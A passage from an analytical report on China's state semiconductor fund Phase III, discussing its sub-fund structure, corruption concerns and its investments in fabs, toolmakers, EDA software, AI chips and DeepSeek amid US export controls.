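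The guidance addresses government funds in general and probably covers Phase III, since the Finance Ministry is the largest shareholder. But guidance of this kind sets policy and leaves the detailed rules to others, and Phase III does not appear to have published any detailed rules of its own. The guidance is also unlikely to have caused the new structure, because Huaxin Dingxin and Guotou Jixin already existed when it came out.

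These rules could reduce the fear that the 2022 investigations created among honest managers, and they would not protect anyone who took a bribe. But a bad investment can look much the same whether the manager misjudged the company or took its money. An exemption for diligent staff therefore depends on good records of why they chose each company, which the Big Fund does not publish.

### Why China may have divided the money

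One explanation is that China wanted to prevent a repeat of the 2022 corruption cases, which stopped the Big Fund from investing for months. When one firm manages everything, a corrupt manager can influence every investment. With several firms, a company that refuses to pay a bribe can try another sub-fund, and an investigation at one firm need not stop the others from investing.

But dividing the money does not by itself improve supervision. It gives companies three managers they might bribe, each still controlling tens of billions of yuan. It is also odd that Sino IC Capital received the largest sub-fund if Beijing had lost confidence in it. Perhaps the authorities thought replacing its leaders was enough, and wanted to keep a firm that already knew the industry and managed the holdings of the first two phases.

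DQ India, Qi and Shilov all describe the sub-funds, but none of them links the new structure to the corruption cases. The argument that it was designed as a safeguard against corruption therefore rests on its timing, after the cases, and on its likely effects, some of which would help prevent corruption.

The other common-sense explanation is that different technologies need different managers. This fits the AI fund well, because judging AI companies takes different knowledge from judging chip factories. It fits the other two less well. Guotou Jixin invests in equipment and materials firms, and Shilov reports that the first 93 billion yuan, apparently Huaxin Dingxin's money, will also go to makers of materials and chipmaking equipment. If that is right, the two managers cover much the same field, which could create useful competition but does not divide the work by technology.

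A third possibility is that large investors wanted a say in how the money was spent. Bloomberg's sources had named SDIC and the city of Shanghai as contributors to Phase III. An arm of SDIC now manages one sub-fund, and a firm under a Shanghai state-asset manager runs another. No source says that they received these roles in return for their money, but Phase I had similar ties. China Development Bank set up Sino IC Capital in 2014 and owned 45% of it, and the bank's investment arm was one of Phase I's largest shareholders. If the new structure was meant mainly to prevent corruption, it is surprising that state investors are again so closely tied to the firms they are supposed to supervise.

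## What Phase III has invested in, January 2025 to December 2026

Phase III's investments with known prices total about 20 billion yuan, less than 6% of its registered capital. More than four-fifths of this 20 billion went to SMIC's and Hua Hong's factories. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the fund would concentrate on lithography and chip design software. By December 2026 it had made one sizeable investment in design software, but no stake in a maker of lithography machines was publicly known.

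### New controls and a reported change of plan

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 more types of chipmaking tool and three types of software. It also put 140 companies on its trade blacklist, many of them Chinese toolmakers. The companies included Piotech, which makes deposition machines, and Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier of chip-design (EDA) software. Chinese designers of AI processors, which had been buying HBM from abroad, now needed a domestic supplier.

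In late May 2025 the US government began requiring licences for sales of EDA software to China. It dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal, but Chinese designers had seen how quickly they could lose the software. The concession did not cover chipmaking tools or HBM. In the South China Morning Post in June 2026, Cao (2026) still described US export controls as tightening.

Bloomberg's report appeared while the EDA requirement was in force. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *China to pivot $50 billion chip fund to fighting U.S. squeeze*, the fund's executives had decided to focus on lithography and EDA instead of supporting toolmakers in general. Possible recipients included Empyrean and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes lithography machines. The reasoning was that some Chinese etching and deposition machines were already world-class, while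 Chinese lithography was decades behind ASML.

Bloomberg also reported that Phase III had raised only part of its capital. It said the authorities had become more selective because earlier spending had produced limited breakthroughs, although officials expected the shortfall to be temporary. Shareholders have years to pay, but if Bloomberg's explanation is right, doubts about the fund's results caused some of the delay.

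### The known investments

The table covers investments by Phase III and its three sub-funds. "AI fund" means the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

| Became public | Company | What it makes | Investor | Sum or stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Piotech Jianke | Machines that bond and stack chips, including HBM | Guotou Jixin | Up to 450 million yuan |
| November 2025 | Nantong Crystal | Synthetic quartz for photomasks | Guotou Jixin | 25% |
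| December 2025 | SMIC South | Logic chips of 14 nanometres and below | Phase III itself | $1.832 billion for 8.36% |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | AI models | AI fund | $150 million for about 0.28% |
| July 2026 | Aijieko Xin | AI chips | AI fund | Price not public |
| By August 2026 | YunSilicon | Chips that connect processors in a network | AI fund, probably | Price not public |
| By August 2026 | TsingMicro | AI chips that compute inside memory | AI fund, probably | Price not public |
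| By August 2026 | Tiansui Xinyuan | Circuit designs for car cameras and displays | Huaxin Dingxin | 300 million yuan for 31.58% |
| By August 2026 | Anhui Juhe | Bases for packages that combine several chips | Huaxin Dingxin | 18% |
| August 2026 | Shenyang Zhengxin | Gas-delivery parts for chipmaking tools, through a company it bought | Guotou Jixin | Price not public |
| August 2026 | Primarius | EDA software | Guotou Jixin | 950 million yuan |
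| September 2026 | Hua Hong's new Wuxi company | Power, analog and other specialty chips | Huaxin Dingxin | $625.5 million for 15% |

Phase III money also went into a share placement for AMEC's purchase of a company that makes polishing tools, which flatten the wafer between layers.

The list is probably incomplete. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, said the AI fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects. Wei did not name the projects or say how much the fund had invested, according to a comparison of state funds on the Chinese portal Sina. Press reports of smaller deals often omit the price too.

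### Most of the known money went to fabs

Phase III and Huaxin Dingxin committed about 13 billion yuan to SMIC South and 4.2 billion to Hua Hong's new company, at the exchange rates of the time. These commitments make up about 86% of the known total. Fabs received 67% of Phase I and 75% of Phase II, by the brokers' counts.

The comparison is rough because listed chipmakers have to report large deals and small private companies do not. The deals without reported prices are unlikely to change fabs' share much. If they added 3 billion yuan to the total, fabs would still account for three-quarters of it.

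However, the fund has spent so little that its final allocation could be very different. Guotou Jixin's two investments with known prices total only 2% of its 71 billion yuan. If it eventually puts most of its capital into equipment, materials and software, Phase III will have supported these areas far more than the earlier phases did.

#### SMIC South

SMIC South, SMIC's subsidiary for advanced processes, runs the company's 7-nanometre process and falls under the US fab rules of 2022. In *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026), the research firm Trivium China interpreted the investment as money to expand 7-nanometre capacity.

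In its stock exchange filing, SMIC gave the more modest purpose of reducing the subsidiary's debt relative to its assets. Both purposes may be real, since a company with less debt can borrow more for expansion. But SMIC South will have to expand with Chinese tools, foreign tools it already owns, or tools it can still import.

The filing also gives the contributions of the other investors:

| Investor | Contribution, $ billion | Share of new money |
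|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 3.663 | 47% |
| Three Shanghai state investors | 2.283 | 29% |
| Phase III | 1.832 | 24% |
| Total | 7.778 | 100% |

Shanghai's state investors therefore contributed more than Phase III. The combined stake of the three Big Fund phases fell from 37.6% to 32.6% because Phases I and II did not buy new shares. Phase III can nominate one member of the supervisory board but no directors.

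TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) presented six state banks as investors in SMIC South alongside Phase III, but SMIC's filing does not list them. The banks own shares in Phase III, so their money reached SMIC South through the fund, and adding it to Phase III's investment would count it twice.

The investors had to pay 40% of their contributions by the end of 2025 and the rest by the end of 2026. Phase III's second installment is about $1.1 billion, and some of it may still have been unpaid in early December.

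SMIC's filing also helps show who manages Phase III's money outside the sub-funds. SMIC describes Phase III as a self-managed fund but names Sino IC Capital as the manager of Phases I and II. Sino IC Capital therefore probably did not manage this investment, the largest Phase III is known to have made. The three phases still share some leaders. Huang Dengshan, a director of SMIC, is a vice-president of all three and abstained when SMIC's board voted on the deal.

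#### Hua Hong

On 7 August 2026 TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade publication ijiwei, reported that Phase III had stopped funding mature-node fabs and turned to packaging, equipment, materials and AI chips. None of the fund's investments known at that time was in a mature-node fab. But the report left out the fund's investment in SMIC South, so its claim that the fund was moving away from fabs in general was already wrong.

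The narrower claim about mature-node fabs stopped being true less than a month later, on 1 September, when Hua Hong announced a new production line in Wuxi with Huaxin Dingxin as one of the investors. *Hua Hong and Subsidiary to Invest over $2.1 Billion in Wuxi Phase III* (Chen Junjie, 2026), in the newspaper National Business Daily, gives the terms from the company's filing. Huaxin Dingxin agreed to pay $625.5 million for 15% of a company with registered capital of $4.17 billion. Hua Hong and its subsidiary took 51%, a Wuxi investment company 20% and a China Development Bank entity 14%.

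Some conditions of the deal had still not been met on 1 September. *Hua Hong's Wuxi Phase III Raises Its Capital to $4.17 Billion* (Yicai, 2026) reports that by 8 October the company register showed Huaxin Dingxin with its 15% stake. This confirms the ownership, but not that the investors have paid.

The line will process about 55,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. Hua Hong calls it a specialty line, and the published terms do not give its process in nanometres. TrendForce's *China’s 2nd-largest Foundry Hua Hong Unveils US$2B Wuxi Expansion* (2026) links the new capacity to shortages of power and analog chips, which generally use mature processes.

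Hua Hong had a commercial reason to expand. Its fabs ran at 102.8% of stated capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its quarterly revenue reached a record $717.5 million. The US controls mostly don't restrict mature-node production, so this investment is also weak evidence that Phase III is responding to them. It looks more like the fab-building of the first two phases.

Phase III took no part in SMIC's purchase of the remaining 49% of SMIC North, a subsidiary that runs mature-node lines in Beijing. SMIC completed the deal in June 2026, paying the sellers with new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan. Phase I, one of the sellers, exchanged its stake in SMIC North for SMIC shares, which made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder. Cao saw the deal as a sign that Beijing still relied on the fund's "financial muscle", but the fund put in no new cash.

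### Equipment, materials and design software

Guotou Jixin's investment in Piotech Jianke was the first Phase III project to become publicly known. Piotech Jianke is a subsidiary of the blacklisted toolmaker Piotech. Its products include machines for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked chips directly at their metal contacts. HBM makers can use the technique to build denser stacks.

Piotech Jianke was still a very young business, with revenue of about 1.1 million yuan and a loss of 37.5 million in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce. The funding round valued it at 2.5 billion yuan before the new investment. Few ordinary investors would pay that much for a company with almost no sales, so this is one of the clearer cases in which state money may have made a difference. Phase I of the Big Fund had also supported its parent company, Piotech, in its early years.

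Nantong Crystal is the closest Phase III has come to investing in lithography. The company makes synthetic quartz, the raw material for the transparent plate of a photomask. TrendForce reported that its registered capital rose from 300 million to 400 million yuan when Guotou Jixin took its 25% stake, so the sub-fund presumably bought all the new shares. It may have paid more than 100 million yuan, because new shares often cost more than their registered value. A domestic supply of quartz would help China make its own photomasks, but it would not replace ASML's lithography machines.

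The investment in Shenyang Zhengxin supports a foreign acquisition. The Chinese parts maker Fuchuang Precision and other investors used this company to buy control of Compart, a Singapore-based supplier of parts that regulate gas flow in chipmaking tools. Compart has more than 70% of the world market for one type of gas-flow block, according to *State Big Fund's Moves Come to Light*, a 2026 article from the brokerage news service Quanshang China on ifeng. The buyers took control in May 2025, and Guotou Jixin appeared on the register in July 2026. Through the acquisition, China gained an established supplier without having to develop the technology at home.

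Primarius received the largest known sum in this group. Eastmoney (2026) reported in *950 Million Yuan* that Guotou Jixin bought about 90% of a 1.05 billion yuan share placement at 38.92 yuan a share. Investors' bids set the price at 39% above the minimum. The investment partly supports Bloomberg's report, which named EDA as one of two priorities, but the money went to a different company from the one Bloomberg mentioned, and more than a year after Washington had dropped its licence requirement.

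Primarius held the placement as part of its purchase of Ruicheng Xinwei and Naneng Micro. AMEC and Shenyang Zhengxin were also buying businesses. Bloomberg had reported that the fund's executives wanted to encourage mergers to give China fewer, stronger companies, and that prediction has proved more accurate than the one about lithography. Mergers can reduce duplicated research, but some of the fund's money then goes to a business's previous owners instead of paying for new engineers or machines.

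Huaxin Dingxin's two smaller investments are harder to classify. TrendForce groups both under advanced packaging and "IP integration" (IP here means circuit designs that chip companies license). Anhui Juhe fits the packaging label, but Tiansui Xinyuan's main business is designs for processing images in cars. Counting its 300 million yuan as packaging would overstate Phase III's spending in that area.

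### AI chips and DeepSeek

The AI fund has invested in companies that make several types of chip, which TrendForce describes as a way of spreading risk. YunSilicon makes chips that carry data between processors. TsingMicro's chips do calculations within the memory to avoid moving data back and forth. Aijieko Xin designs general-purpose AI accelerators.

These stakes may be small. When the AI fund invested in Aijieko Xin in July 2026, the company's registered capital rose from about 5.28 million to 5.41 million yuan, according to the National Business Daily. If the fund took the whole increase and bought no existing shares, it owns about 2.4%.

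The AI fund's best-known investment is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that develops AI models. DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, which valued it at about 400 billion yuan, a source told the South China Morning Post. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed about 20 billion. People had speculated that the Big Fund would lead the round.

The AI fund ended up with a minor role. It invested $150 million, according to the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, or about 2% of the money raised. Tencent invested ten times as much. The company register lists the AI fund's stake in DeepSeek as about 0.28%, as Eastmoney (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's First Funding Round Is Complete*, which is roughly consistent with the reported investment and the valuation.

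Most outside investors put their money into a partnership led by Liang, whereas the AI fund holds its shares in DeepSeek directly. A direct stake may give the state a clearer view of the company, but 0.28% carries almost no voting power. Fortune (2026) calls the AI fund one of the vehicles leading Beijing's AI efforts. Its investment in DeepSeek probably matters more as a sign of official support than as a source of money.

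### Lithography and high-bandwidth memory

Phase III has no known investment in SMEE. The fund may hold an undisclosed stake, or it may be waiting for a better machine. The state may also be funding lithography in other ways.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinated the companies and research institutes on the project.

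If these unnamed sources were right, China had made more progress in lithography than its announced products suggested. Present evidence does not justify crediting Phase III with that progress, because none of the fund's known investments went to the project and the prototype was complete by early 2025, before the first Phase III investment became public. Tom's Hardware had also thought Huawei was unlikely to need the fund's money to develop lithography machines.

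A working light source is also only one part of a production machine. The mirrors must focus the light precisely, and the machine must align each layer with the last and run for long periods without stopping. A prototype can therefore be a technical achievement and still be years away from use in a fab.

Phase III has so far invested in HBM only indirectly, through the tool supplier Piotech Jianke, although Huaxin Securities forecast in 2024 that the fund would prioritize HBM. Phase II owns about 8.73% of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that has been developing HBM, but no direct Phase III stake in the company has become public.

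CXMT may need the fund less than it used to. Both CXMT and YMTC turned to the capital markets in 2026, according to TrendForce. A company that can sell shares to the public has less need for another large state investment, so Phase III can support suppliers that are too small or too risky to list.

### Other money and other policies

Purchasing rules may do more for Chinese toolmakers than the fund's investments in them. Reuters reported in late December 2025 that authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The government had not published the rule, but officials applied it when companies asked for permission to build or expand a fab. They were more flexible about advanced lines where Chinese tools were unavailable.

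Such a rule gives domestic toolmakers customers, which a shareholder cannot provide. It also means that investing in a fab can help toolmakers. Much of the money Phase I spent on fabs went on imported machines, but if Hua Hong has to equip half of its new line with Chinese tools, some of Huaxin Dingxin's money will reach domestic suppliers.

Demand for Chinese parts was already growing before Phase III invested. Fuchuang Precision expected its revenue to rise 22% to 45% in the first half of 2026, ifeng reported, which the company credited to the worldwide upturn in the chip industry. Guotou Jixin did not invest in Shenyang Zhengxin until the end of July, so that investment cannot explain the expected growth.

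Beijing also raised the political priority of chips. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. State companies and local governments then set up or enlarged funds of their own:

- Shanghai's third chip fund increased its registered capital more than elevenfold to 6 billion yuan, according to TrendForce's *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B* (2026).
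- The state insurer China Life announced a chip fund of 5 billion yuan in July 2026, which Feng (2026) described in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds*.
- CXMT, Alibaba, AMEC and state-backed investors formed a fund of 3.91 billion yuan for advanced technology. CXMT holds the largest share, 30%, according to Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*.

These three funds have about 15 billion yuan between them, which is small next to Phase III's registered capital but not far below the 20 billion yuan that Phase III is known to have committed to companies. Some public investors also own stakes in more than one chip fund. Shanghai Guosheng, for example, is a shareholder in Phase III and owns 17.52% of Shanghai's second chip fund, and both funds invested in SMIC South.
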